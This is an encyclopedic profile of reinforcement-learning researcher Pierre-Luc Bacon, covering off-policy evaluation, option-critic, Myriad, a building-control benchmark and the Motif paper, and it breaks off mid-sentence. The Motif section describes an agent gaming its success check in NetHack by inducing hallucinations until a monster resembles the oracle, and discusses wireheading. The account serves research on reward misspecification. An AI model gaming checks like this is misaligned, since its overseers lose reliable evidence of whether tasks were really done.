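# Pierre-Luc Bacon: reinforcement learning, reward misspecification and language-model robustness

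## Bacon's career, research question and public statements

Pierre-Luc Bacon is a computer scientist at Université de Montréal. He works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience how to act to earn reward. In that field he is best known for option-critic, a method for agents to learn their own multi-step courses of action. AI safety readers are more likely to know him from two papers with many authors. One is Motif, in which an agent trained partly on a language model's judgments passed the check on its task without doing the task. The other, written with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, examines whether larger language models are harder to attack.

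### Career

Bacon earned his doctorate in computer science at McGill University in Montreal. He finished in 2018 under Doina Precup, according to *Dr. Pierre Luc Bacon*, an entry in the third-party directory ScholarLink. McGill listed the two together as contacts for its reinforcement learning course. He then went to Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher. While he was there, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill wrote *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019), on a problem his group still studies. The paper appeared at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning.

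Bacon joined Université de Montréal's Department of Computer Science and Operations Research in December 2019, according to *Pierre-Luc Bacon* from IVADO, a Montreal AI consortium to which he belongs. The Canadian research organization CIFAR appointed him to one of its AI chairs in 2020 and renewed the appointment in 2025. CIFAR's *Pierre-Luc Bacon* also lists two paper prizes from 2017 and names health, environmental sustainability and drug design as areas where he applies his methods.

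Bacon is a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and an associate professor, though some pages still list his earlier rank. Mila's *Portrait of Pierre-Luc Bacon* has "associate professor" in the heading but "assistant professor" in the biography beneath it. The French version, *Portrait de Pierre-Luc Bacon*, has "professeur agrégé", the equivalent of associate professor, in both places.

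### How reinforcement learning works

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent observes a *state*, picks an *action* and receives a number, the *reward*. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance. For a program that runs a building's heating, the state might be the hour and the temperatures indoors and out, the action a boiler setting, and the reward a score that drops as the energy bill or the occupants' discomfort rises. Researchers model such a problem as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

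The agent's rule for choosing is its *policy*, $\pi(a|s)$: the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The aim is a high *return*, the sum of rewards over time. The value of a policy is its expected return over $T$ steps,

$$v(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\,\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the *horizon*, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%.

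One way to find a good policy is to start with a bad one and improve it by degrees. The policy is usually a neural network, and its adjustable numbers $\theta$ determine the action probabilities. A *policy gradient* is the direction in which to shift $\theta$ so that expected return rises fastest. A standard result lets the agent estimate it from experience alone:

$$\nabla_\theta v = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right],$$

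with $G$ the return of the whole run. In practice the agent runs its policy, notes the return, and shifts $\theta$ so as to make the actions it took more probable, by an amount proportional to that return. Good actions turn up more often in high-return runs, so over many runs their probabilities rise relative to the others.

The effect of a single action is harder to isolate in a longer run. In a 10-step task, each action may account for a fair part of the return, but in a 1,000-step task the effect of the third action is mixed with those of 999 others, and the agent may need far more runs to pick it out.

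### The curse of the horizon

Bacon's group studies difficulties that grow with the number of steps, which Mila describes as the "curse of the horizon" in reinforcement learning and optimal control. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) introduced the phrase for a narrower problem, a difficulty in *off-policy evaluation*. The phrase is modeled on the "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in computation as a problem gains variables. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do from data that a different policy produced. For example, a hospital with years of records of how its doctors dosed a drug might want to know how patients would fare under another dosing rule before anyone tries it.

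The classic tool is importance sampling, which weights each record by how likely the new rule $\pi$ would have been to produce it, relative to the doctors' policy $\mu$. The ratio at each step is $\rho_t = \pi(a_t|s_t)/\mu(a_t|s_t)$, and the record's weight is the product of these ratios. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of about 13,800, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003.

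Suppose the doctors choose between a high and a low dose by coin flip, and the new rule picks the high dose with probability 0.55. The ratio is then 1.1 for every high dose in the record and 0.9 for every low one. A record of 100 straight high doses would get a weight of 13,800, but in practice never occurs. A typical record, with equal numbers of high and low doses, gets about 0.6. The average weight is exactly 1, and at 100 steps the variance of the weights is 1.7. At 1,000 steps the typical weight is 0.007 and the variance is about 21,000. If every patient's return were 1, the hospital would need about 170 records of 100 steps to bring the standard error of its estimate down to 0.1, or about 2.1 million records of 1,000 steps. These two policies barely differ, and if the new rule picked the high dose 90% of the time, the variance at 100 steps would be around $3 \times 10^{21}$.

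Liu and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. As the horizon grows, the crude estimate (the total return times the full product of ratios) shrinks exponentially toward zero on almost every record, at a rate that depends on how much the two policies differ. Its average stays correct only because a few extremely rare records have enormous weights, and its variance grows at least exponentially in $T$. The proof assumes, among other things, that the process under the old policy settles into stable long-run behavior and that the single-step ratios stay away from zero and infinity.

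Two refinements reduce the number of ratios multiplied together. *Per-decision* importance sampling weights the reward at step $t$ by the product of the first $t$ ratios only, because a reward cannot depend on later decisions. *Stationary* importance sampling weights each reward by a single ratio instead of a product. This ratio is the probability that the new policy would be in this state and take this action at step $t$, divided by the same probability under the old policy. If a dose had no effect on the patient's later condition, the ratio would stay at 1.1 or 0.9 however long the treatment lasted.

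It is tempting to think that the more terms one drops, the better the estimate. Liu and colleagues show otherwise with three tasks of only two steps each, for which they work out the exact variance of every estimator (lower is better):

| Task | Crude | Per-decision | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.12 | 0.2448 | 0.20 |
| 1b | 0.5424 | 0.4528 | 0.52 |
| 1c | 0.2304 | 0.2688 | 0.32 |

In task 1c the order is the reverse of what intuition suggests, even though the stationary estimator has perfect knowledge of its ratios.

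A simple task reproduces the figures for 1a. The old policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability at both steps, and the new one picks A with probability 0.6. The first step gives a reward of 1 for either action. The second gives 0 for A and 1 for B, so the new policy's true value is 1.4. The first step's ratio multiplies both estimates equally, so these calculations omit it. The crude estimate weights the total reward by the second step's ratio, which gives 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 if the second action is A and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 if it is B. The per-decision estimate weights only the second reward, which gives 1 for A and 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for B. Both estimates average 1.4, but the per-decision values are twice as far apart because the crude estimate's small weight on B happens to offset B's larger reward, and leaving the first reward unweighted removes that offset.

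More generally, each refinement replaces a term in a sum by its average given partial information. This never increases the variance of that term, but it can change the covariances between terms in a way that increases the variance of the sum. Liu and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the per-decision estimator to do at least as well as the crude one, which is roughly that the trajectories the new policy favors should also have high reward. They expect this to hold where the new policy is close to optimal. In the example, however, the new policy favors the action that gives no reward.

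The intuition is more reliable over long horizons. The variance of the stationary estimator grows no faster than $T^2$, provided that the single-step ratios and the long-run ratios of state frequencies are both bounded and a technical continuity condition holds. When rewards are steady and undiscounted, the return grows in proportion to $T$, so with quadratic variance the error stays a constant percentage of the return. Liu and colleagues also construct a task in which the variance reaches $T^2$. The first action sends the agent down one of two corridors, only one of which gives rewards, and the estimate from a single run is either zero or twice the true value.

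The per-decision estimator's variance gets down to $T^2$ only under stronger conditions, including that the largest single-step ratio times $\gamma$ is at most 1. With a ratio of 1.1, $\gamma$ must be about 0.91 or lower, so a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. The estimator then avoids exponential variance largely because distant rewards count for so little. With $\gamma$ close enough to 1 and steady rewards, its variance is exponential as well.

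A larger caveat is that the stationary estimator's $T^2$ result assumes the correct ratios are known. In practice nobody knows how often an untried policy would visit each state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* treats this as the key challenge, because analysts typically don't know the environment's transition probabilities, and proposes learning the ratios from the data. Liu and colleagues show that if the learned ratios have a mean squared error of $\epsilon$, the estimate has a mean squared error of order $T^2(1+\epsilon)$. If $\epsilon$ grew in proportion to the horizon, the total would grow as $T^3$, which is still far better than exponential growth. But an estimate built on learned ratios is often biased, and once the ratios are fixed, averaging over more records does not remove the bias they cause. The method avoids exponential growth in variance but requires solving a hard modeling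 problem, which is usually worthwhile at 1,000 steps but may not be at five.

Bacon's group now uses the phrase for more than off-policy evaluation. CIFAR connects it to his recent work on world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. An agent can compute a policy gradient by differentiating through a chain of these predictions, but long chains tend to make optimization very difficult. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, which Mila lists among his publications, reports that commonly used transformer models worsen this problem by sending gradients along roundabout paths, and proposes a design with more direct paths.

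A more recent paper on Mila's list, about learning from a fixed dataset, reports a case where long horizons help. Most such methods penalize actions outside the data or keep their simulated runs short. Bacon and his co-authors dropped the penalty and found that simulated runs of several hundred steps were then essential to keep the agent from overestimating its prospects. Option-critic and Myriad, a later set of control problems, address long tasks in other ways.

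### Public statements on AI safety

A limited search of news coverage, French-language media and talks found no statement by Bacon on AI safety, risk or governance. The search did not cover the signatories of open letters. Yoshua Bengio, a Mila professor who co-authored a 2022 paper with Bacon, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Bengio's signature is evidence only of his own opinion.

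Bacon has, however, co-written texts on neighboring subjects. The most explicit is the abstract of *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, which starts from the premise that aligning AI systems with human values is critical to deploying them safely. The paper itself addresses a technical gap in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy expert demonstrations. Standard methods assume that the experts maximize expected return and look only at the current state, but behavioral economists have found that people are sensitive to risk and draw on past experience. A system built on these standard assumptions can therefore miss some of the behavior it is supposed to copy.

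Bacon also co-authored a paper on conditional value-at-risk, a risk measure that averages the worst few percent of outcomes. If one policy always returns 10 and another returns 12 in 95% of runs and −20 in the rest, the second has the higher expected return (10.4 against 10), but the first has the higher average over the worst 5% (10 against −20). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, argues that this difference matters because a violation may be rare and still catastrophic, and a smooth numerical penalty may not capture it. Conditional value-at-risk depends on whole trajectories, whereas the usual algorithms break a return into steps. Bacon and his co-authors reformulate it with a reward at every step, so that versions of those algorithms apply and provably converge.

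Another paper on Mila's list, about AI-written code, examines training signals that a model can satisfy without fixing the underlying vulnerability. Its method runs the program and looks for a working attack instead of asking a model to judge the source code. In the experiments, every policy learned to score well on its own training reward, but those trained on the execution-based reward produced code that did better on held-out tests of function and security.

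## Option-critic and Myriad: two ways to handle long tasks

A robot that crosses a building in 1,000 small movements has 1,000 decisions to learn from. If it could choose "go to the next doorway" and leave the movements to a routine, it might have ten decisions. With option-critic, the agent learns such routines from reward alone. Myriad's methods instead use equations for how a system changes over time to compute a whole sequence of controls at once.

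### Options

Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalized multi-step courses of action as *options* in 1999. An option $o$ has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the option may start;
- an *internal policy* $\pi_o(a|s)$, which picks actions while the option runs;
- a *termination function* $\beta_o(s)$, the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state $s$.

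The option "go to the north door" might start anywhere in a room, steer toward the door and end there with probability 1. Whenever an option ends, a separate *policy over options* picks the next one. An option with a termination probability of 0.1 everywhere lasts ten steps on average. If the probability is 1 everywhere, the option lasts one step, so the agent has to choose again at every step.

A designer can write options by hand, but getting an agent to find them proved difficult. Most early methods searched for subgoals, such as doorways, and then learned a policy for reaching each one. Bacon, Harb and Precup point out in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) that this search scales badly, and that learning to reach a subgoal can take as much work as solving the entire task. Another difficulty is that single actions are enough to achieve the highest possible return in any Markov decision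 process, so maximizing return does not by itself favor long options.

### How option-critic learns

In option-critic, the designer specifies only the number of options. Every option may start in any state, which leaves the internal policies, the termination functions and the policy over options to learn. The "critic" in the name is a set of value estimates. $Q(s,o)$ is the expected return from running option $o$ in state $s$, $Q(s,o,a)$ is the same with $a$ as the first action, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from choosing an option afresh. The simplest version of the algorithm runs as follows:

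1. Pick an option $o$, usually the one with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one.
2. Draw an action $a$ from the option's internal policy, take it, and observe the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$.
3. Move the estimate $Q(s,o,a)$ toward $r + \gamma\big[(1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\max_{o'}Q(s',o')\big]$.
4. Adjust the internal policy so that actions with higher estimated value become more probable.
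5. Adjust the termination function at $s'$, according to whether continuing with $o$ is worth more or less than choosing afresh.
6. End the option with probability $\beta_o(s')$. If it ends, pick a new one; otherwise return to step 2 with the same option.

The target in step 3 averages over whether the current option continues or terminates. If the current option is worth 0.8 in the new state, the best option is worth 1.0 and the termination probability is 0.25, the bracketed term equals 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.85.

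Steps 4 and 5 rest on two theorems, which extend the ordinary policy gradient to options. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the internal policies and $\phi$ those of the termination functions. The *intra-option policy gradient theorem* gives

$$\nabla_\theta v = \sum_{s,o}\mu(s,o)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_o(a|s)\,Q(s,o,a),$$

where $\mu(s,o)$ is the discounted frequency with which the agent is in state $s$ with option $o$ running. In words, an action should become more probable in proportion to its value for the whole task, including everything that happens after the option ends. Subgoal methods, by contrast, train each option on a reward of its own and ignore the effect on the rest of the task.

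The *termination gradient theorem* gives

$$\nabla_\phi v = -\sum_{s',o}\mu'(s',o)\,\nabla_\phi\beta_o(s')\,A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o)=Q(s',o)-V(s'),$$

where $\mu'$ is the discounted frequency of arriving in $s'$ with $o$ running. The *advantage* $A$ is the value of continuing minus the value of choosing afresh. If it is positive, the minus sign makes termination less likely, and the option gets longer. If it is negative, termination becomes more likely.

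### The four-rooms, pinball and Atari tests

Bacon and his co-authors first tried the method on a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal in the east doorway and nothing otherwise. Each move had a one-third chance of failing and sending the agent to a random neighboring cell. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random place in the lower right room. Option-critic had learned the original task about as fast as two learners without options (an actor-critic and SARSA, a standard value-based method). Averaged over 350 runs, it recovered faster than both after the goal moved. With four or eight options, the options tended to end near the doorways, where a human designer would probably have ended them, although the algorithm has no built-in information about doorways.

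*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) re-examines these results and suggests a cause other than the long actions. Liu and Jing forced every option to end after one step, which removes long actions. In a version of four rooms where each move gives a reward of −1, the expected number of steps to the goal still fell from 963 with one option to 123 with eight. With learned termination, it fell from 963 to 117. With the original reward, learned termination shortened episodes by 12% to 24% when there were two options, but lengthened them by 11% to 37% when there were eight.

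Liu and Jing trace the benefit of extra options to a flaw in how each one learns. The original settings make the internal policies so sensitive that an estimated advantage of 0.032 raises an action's probability from 25% to over 99.9% in a single update. The option then almost never tries anything else in that state, so it cannot discover a mistake. A typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 60% of states. Extra options did not lower that figure, but they lowered the chance that all options were stuck in the same state, from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Adding 10% random actions during the second half of training cut a single option's average from 307 steps to 55, about the same as eight options without the random actions.

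The goal stays in one place in these experiments, so they do not directly test the recovery result. But the actor-critic in the original comparison used the same sensitive setting, and it may have been stuck in many states when the goal moved. If so, some of option-critic's lead came from having spare policies.

The pinball test uses continuous positions and velocities. The agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target. It receives a penalty of 5 for each push and 1 for each step without one, and a reward of 10,000 on arrival. With two, three or four options, the agent learned a nearly optimal set of options within 40 episodes. An earlier method needed 10 episodes of preparation before it could use each new option.

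On four Atari games, option-critic learned eight options directly from screen images. It beat the original DQN, a deep learning agent that chooses one action at a time, on Asterix, Seaquest and Zaxxon but not on Ms. Pac-Man. In a separate Seaquest run with two options, one specialized in moving up and the other in moving down. The Atari runs needed a correction to the termination rule because the options became shorter without it.

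### Why options shrink

The termination gradient causes this. If the agent picks options greedily, $V(s)$ is the value of the best option. The advantage is then zero for the best option and negative for all others, so the updates can raise a termination probability but never lower it.

Suppose the current option is worth 0.8 and the best is worth 1.0. The advantage is −0.2, so termination becomes more likely. If noise in the estimates later reverses the ranking, the other option's termination probability rises too, and neither probability comes back down. For the Atari games, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage so that an option within 0.01 of the best would run for longer.

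Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave a rationale for this correction. Choosing an option takes more computation than following one, so they penalize the agent by a *deliberation cost* $\eta$ whenever an option ends. The termination update then uses $A+\eta$ in place of $A$. With $\eta = 0.3$, the option in the example has an adjusted advantage of −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, so the update makes termination less likely. Longer options also spread the penalty over more steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty per step is 0.3 for a one-step option and about 0.03 for one that continues with probability 0.9.

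Without the cost, termination probabilities in their Atari experiments quickly rose to 100%. With it, the agent in Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, kept an option along each corridor and switched at certain intersections. The effect on scores was less consistent. Harb and his co-authors tried nine settings, which varied the size of the cost and whether the agent looked ahead to future costs:

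| Game | No cost | Best of nine settings | Worst of nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 | 285 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 8,700 | 700 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 | 182 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 | 0 |

In 9 of the 36 combinations of game and setting, the score was lower than with no cost. The right cost is hard to choose partly because it depends on the scale of a game's rewards. A cost of 0.02 matters when options differ in value by 0.01 but hardly matters when they differ by 10.

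### Other termination rules

*The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) took reward out of the termination rule. Precup was a co-author, but Bacon was not. The internal policies still maximize return, but the termination functions minimize the entropy of the state in which an option ends, a measure of how unpredictable that state is. An option that always ends at the same door has zero entropy, while one that is equally likely to end at any of four doors has two bits. In a four-rooms task whose goal moved every 20 episodes, this method learned better than option-critic with a deliberation cost, whose termination probabilities tended to settle at 0 or 1 everywhere. The entropy does not depend on whether the end state is useful, and in practice the algorithm favors states that the option already visits often.

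The more recent *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) keeps the deliberation cost but lets it vary. A fixed cost of 0.3 makes the agent stay in an option worth 0.8 even when one worth 1.0 is available. The paper instead sets the target for the cost at the current option's value minus that of the best alternative, or at zero if the difference is negative. In this example, the option worth 0.8 would have no cost and tend to end, while the option worth 1.0 would have a cost of 0.2 and tend to continue.

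In the four-rooms test, plain option-critic produced options averaging 1.5 steps and episodes averaging 27. With the variable cost, options averaged 3 steps and episodes 19. Another method, which bases the cost on how long an option has run, produced options of 27 steps but episodes of 69, so longer options don't always shorten episodes. When the goal moved in pinball, agents with the variable cost reached it in 52% of the first ten episodes, against 18% with a fixed cost. The size of that gap is uncertain because each method had only ten runs, with standard deviations of 27 and 38 percentage points.

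Even the best of these agents made a new decision every three steps, far more often than an option like "go to the next doorway" would require. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field that shares two authors with the deliberation-cost paper, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) conclude that "it is still not clear what constitutes good structure". They propose judging a method by whether the benefits of its hierarchy justify the effort of finding it, and note that a poorly matched hierarchy can slow learning. By that standard, option-critic's tests are demanding because most involve a single task. An agent that reused its options across many tasks would have more chances to make up for the effort of finding them.

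### Myriad and trajectory optimization

Option-critic needs no model of its environment. For many practical problems, though, scientists already have equations for how the system behaves, and engineers have long used *trajectory optimization* to control such systems. *Myriad* (Howe, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, 2022) is a software package that brings it to machine learning researchers. Nikolaus Howe later worked with Bacon on the robustness of language models.

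The problem is to choose a control $u(t)$ at every moment so as to minimize a total cost:

$$\min_u \int_0^T c(x(t),u(t),t)\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{x}(t)=f(x(t),u(t)),\quad x(0)=x_0.$$

In Myriad's cancer problem, the state $x$ is the density of a tumor, the control $u$ is the strength of a drug, and the cost $c$ combines tumor density with side effects. The function $f$ gives the rate at which the tumor grows or shrinks.

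A computer cannot search over a separate control for each of infinitely many moments. The simplest remedy, *direct single shooting*, uses a finite number of controls (100 in Myriad's benchmark runs) and interpolates between them. The program simulates the system, adds up the cost, works out how each control affected the total, and adjusts all the controls together. It repeats this until the cost stops falling.

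Howe and his co-authors illustrate the idea with a projectile that must be at a height of 100 meters after 100 seconds. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile launched at 480 meters per second ends 1,150 meters too low. Each extra meter per second adds 100 meters to the final height, so the launch speed should rise by 11.5 meters per second, to 491.5.

Single shooting cannot keep the system within safe limits along the way, such as a maximum pressure in a chemical plant. It also has to pass gradients back through the whole simulation, and they can fade over a long horizon, which is one form of the difficulty with long tasks that Bacon's group studies. Myriad therefore includes methods that also treat intermediate states as unknowns and require each piece of the trajectory to end where the next begins. These methods can enforce limits on the state and work on several pieces in parallel.

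Myriad has 17 problems besides a toy case, including vaccination during an epidemic, insulin for diabetes, chemotherapy for HIV, hunting quotas for bears, pesticide use, timber harvesting and landing a rocket. Howe and his co-authors warn against using these problems for real medical or ecological decisions, because the equations leave out too much.

When the equations are unknown, Myriad can learn them as a *neural ordinary differential equation*, in which a neural network computes the rate of change from the current state and control. The program adds up these rates to predict a trajectory, compares it with observed data and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. Trajectory optimization then uses the network in place of $f$. A second, "end-to-end" method computes controls with the current network, compares the resulting trajectory with a demonstration and passes the error back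 through the optimizer to update the network.

The table gives the cost of each plan for six of the problems. Lower is better, and an asterisk marks a plan that missed the final state the problem requires.

| Problem | True equations | Learned network | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 20.57 | 20.57 | 20.58 |
| Glucose | 1,354.02 | 1,354.02 | 1,354.12 |
| Bacteria | −7.98 | −2.72 | −7.60 |
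| Timber harvest | −5,104.67 | −3,928.77 | −500.00 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 87.78 | 242.25* | 36.90* |
| Pendulum | 25.75 | 20.88* | 1.90* |

Learned models matched the true equations on several of the medical and biological problems but did badly on tasks that require precise movement. Cost alone can be misleading. For example, the end-to-end pendulum plan has by far the lowest cost in its row because it used little effort and left the pendulum far from upright. When the form of the equations was known and only the coefficients were unknown, the plans were almost as good as those made with the true equations on all 12 real-world problems tested.

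These are the best scores Howe and colleagues achieved, reported without error bars. All the problems have fewer than ten state variables, and the group chose many of them because traditional methods were known to work on them. The scores are a useful reference for reinforcement learning agents but provide little evidence about larger systems.

### Building2Building

Bacon's group has since built a larger benchmark, *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux, Jang, Rankawat and Bacon, 2026), which tests whether an agent trained to heat, cool and ventilate some buildings can run others. It contains 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 each of six types from houses to medium-sized offices. A house has two controls and a medium office has 36.

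The results so far are mixed. On 100 unfamiliar houses, agents trained on many buildings usually kept the temperature near its target, but they performed very badly in a few. Information such as floor area and year of construction helped, though agents trained on the specific house still did much better. A single policy trained on four building types beat a conventional controller in some of the 20 new buildings tested.

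The agent's reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\big(T_z - T_z^{\text{target}}\big)^2 - w_E\,\frac{E_t}{\bar{E}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of zones in the building, $T_z$ is the temperature in zone $z$, $E_t$ is energy use and $\bar{E}$ is the conventional controller's average energy use. The weight $w_E$ sets how much energy matters relative to comfort. The group tried values from 0 to 5. In a small office, high weights produced a policy that simply switched the heating and cooling off.

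This is unsurprising given the formula. At a weight of 5, running the system at the conventional controller's average subtracts 5 points from the reward per step, as much as letting every room drift 2.2°C from its target. If the rooms would drift less than that, switching off earns more reward than perfect temperature control. This is a simple case of reward misspecification, since each term is reasonable and the problem is how the designers combined them. The same weights barely changed temperatures in a medium office, so a weight that works in one building may fail in another. Taboga and colleagues settled on 0.5, which produced no such policies in their small set of test buildings in winter or summer.

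## Motif: rewards from a language model, and how an agent exploited one

Comfort and energy use are measurable, so a designer can at least write down a reward for a heating system. It is harder to write one for good play in NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) instead derives the reward from a language model's judgments. The paper, on which Bacon is fifth of eight authors, appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations.

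### How Motif builds a reward

NetHack shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Motif turns these messages into a reward in three phases:

1. *Annotation.* Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compares about 500,000 pairs of messages from recorded games. For each pair it picks the message that suggests better progress, or neither.
2. *Reward training.* A small neural network learns to give each message a score that agrees with Llama 2's choices.
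3. *Reinforcement learning.* A new agent plays the game and earns the learned reward, either alone or added to the reward that defines the task.

Llama 2 only judges messages, which requires just general knowledge of the game. It never receives the map or chooses actions. When the researchers had a language model play the game directly, it made no progress.

The second phase assumes that the probability of preferring message $a$ to message $b$ depends on their scores $r$:

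$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}.$$

If "The door opens." scores 1 and "It's solid stone." scores 0, Llama 2 should pick the first 73% of the time. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5 and 4 also give 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to Llama 2's choices as closely as possible. Where Llama 2 picked neither message, training moves the two scores closer together.

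Motif adjusts these scores before the agent receives them. It sets scores below the median to zero, which removes some of the noise in Llama 2's judgments. It also divides a message's score by $n^3$ the $n$th time the message appears in a game. The second appearance is worth an eighth of the first, and endless repetition adds only about 20% to the first reward. Without this reduction, agents fell into endless loops. The learned reward encouraged them to use items such as weapons and armor, but their set of actions did not allow it.

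### Results in NetHack

An agent trained only on the learned reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The game gives points for descending, so the agent trained on the score descended quickly and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The learned reward favored survival. It also rewarded events that often lead to progress, such as opening a door, long before the game gave any points, which shortened the delay between an action and its reward.

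The agent trained on Motif's learned reward also played more like most people would expect. The player starts with a pet, and the score-trained agent killed it in 99.4% of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from taking kills. The Motif agent killed it in 33.4% of games, though this rate varied widely between training runs.

Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded at the tasks of reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels, and neither did agents with a standard novelty bonus. Motif made significant progress on both tasks. On the easier task of reaching the second level, it learned faster than the novelty method but ended up with a lower success rate. Success on the third-level task rose with the size of the Llama 2 model used as the annotator, from 7 billion to 13 billion to 70 billion parameters.

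Short additions to the prompt changed how the agent played. Asking Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximize their gold led to 106% more gold, and asking it to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. A prompt that favored going down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%. As a side effect, the combat prompt raised the ranking of a message about attacking the player's own dog.

### The oracle exploit

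In the hardest task, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. Agents trained on the task reward alone or the learned reward alone never reached the oracle. Agents trained on the sum of the two reached it about 30% of the time, and no earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and his co-authors found that the agent almost never went past the first level.

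The program that checks for success looks only for the oracle's symbol next to the agent's. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures, and the agent learned to use this:

1. It survives for thousands of turns until a yellow mold appears.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. It stands near another monster without attacking.
4. The monster's appearance keeps changing. When it looks like the oracle, the program declares the task complete.

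Llama 2 did not propose this plan. It only compared messages, and the agent found the sequence by trial and error.

In an online discussion of the result, a NetHack player doubted that the trick could work so often. The game has about 385 types of monster, so a 30% chance of seeing the oracle would take around 137 turns beside a monster, which a beginner's character would probably not survive. One of the two lead authors looked again and found that pressing Enter changes the hallucination without advancing the game's clock, so the agent could press it repeatedly without the monster attacking. If every type is equally likely, about 270 presses give an even chance of seeing the oracle.

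A small change to Llama 2's prompt prevented the exploit. The new prompt used the word "messages" instead of "descriptions" and included a request for a comment on uncertainty, but the requested judgment was nearly the same. An agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon to find the real oracle. The two prompts performed about equally well on the game score, so testing them only on that task would not have revealed the exploit.

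The exploit also makes it less clear that larger annotators work better. Agents trained with rewards from the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded at the oracle task much more consistently than those trained with rewards from smaller models. But with the original prompt, most of that success came from hallucination, so part of the improvement may have come from using the exploit more often.

### Composition or a faulty check?

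Klissarov and colleagues use the term *misalignment by composition* for two rewards that lead to good behavior separately but bad behavior when summed. "Good behavior" is a generous description for the task reward, since the agent trained on it alone did nothing wrong mainly because it learned nothing. The same faulty check would have given it 50 points for a hallucinated oracle, and a perfect optimizer of the task reward would take whichever route was quicker and more reliable.

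A clearer case of misalignment by composition would look like this:

| Plan | Reward A | Reward B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (harmless) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Y (harmless) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Z (harmful) | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Here an agent that perfectly optimized either reward alone would choose a harmless plan, and Z scores highest only when the two rewards are added. In the oracle task, one of the two rewards already gave the bad plan the maximum score. The simpler explanation is that the check was faulty from the start, and the learned reward produced the first agent skilled enough to exploit it.

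An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this reading. The researchers closed the known loophole by changing the check so that success did not count during a hallucination. With the two rewards combined, Motif still learned to solve the intended task, although it succeeded less often. The appendix reports success rates but does not examine in detail how this agent played, so it cannot rule out subtler problems.

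The label still points to a practical danger, because a designer who tested each reward separately would have seen no cheating. The faulty check made the exploit possible but does not fully explain it. The agent with the reworded prompt faced the same check but looked for the real oracle, so details of the learned reward also affected whether an agent learned the exploit.

The paper, which Bacon co-wrote, suggests that the same phenomenon may appear in chat agents. D'Oro and Klissarov went further in an online post that Bacon did not co-write. They called the behavior *wireheading*, meaning that an agent manipulates the signal behind its reward instead of doing the task, and argued that engineers may find it hard to predict which systems will do this.

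### Setting limits instead of penalties

Bacon had already worked on the related problem of combining a task with rules about how to do it. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with the game company Ubisoft in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Bacon is the fourth of five authors.

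Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. The usual approach subtracts a penalty for each violation, but the designer must guess how large each penalty should be. If it is too small, the agent ignores the rule, and if it is too large, the agent neglects the goal. Roy and his co-authors tried seven sizes for each penalty. Only 2 of the 49 combinations for two rules, and none of the 343 for three, produced an agent that obeyed every rule and performed well.

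Their alternative lets the designer state the desired frequencies directly and leaves the penalties to the algorithm:

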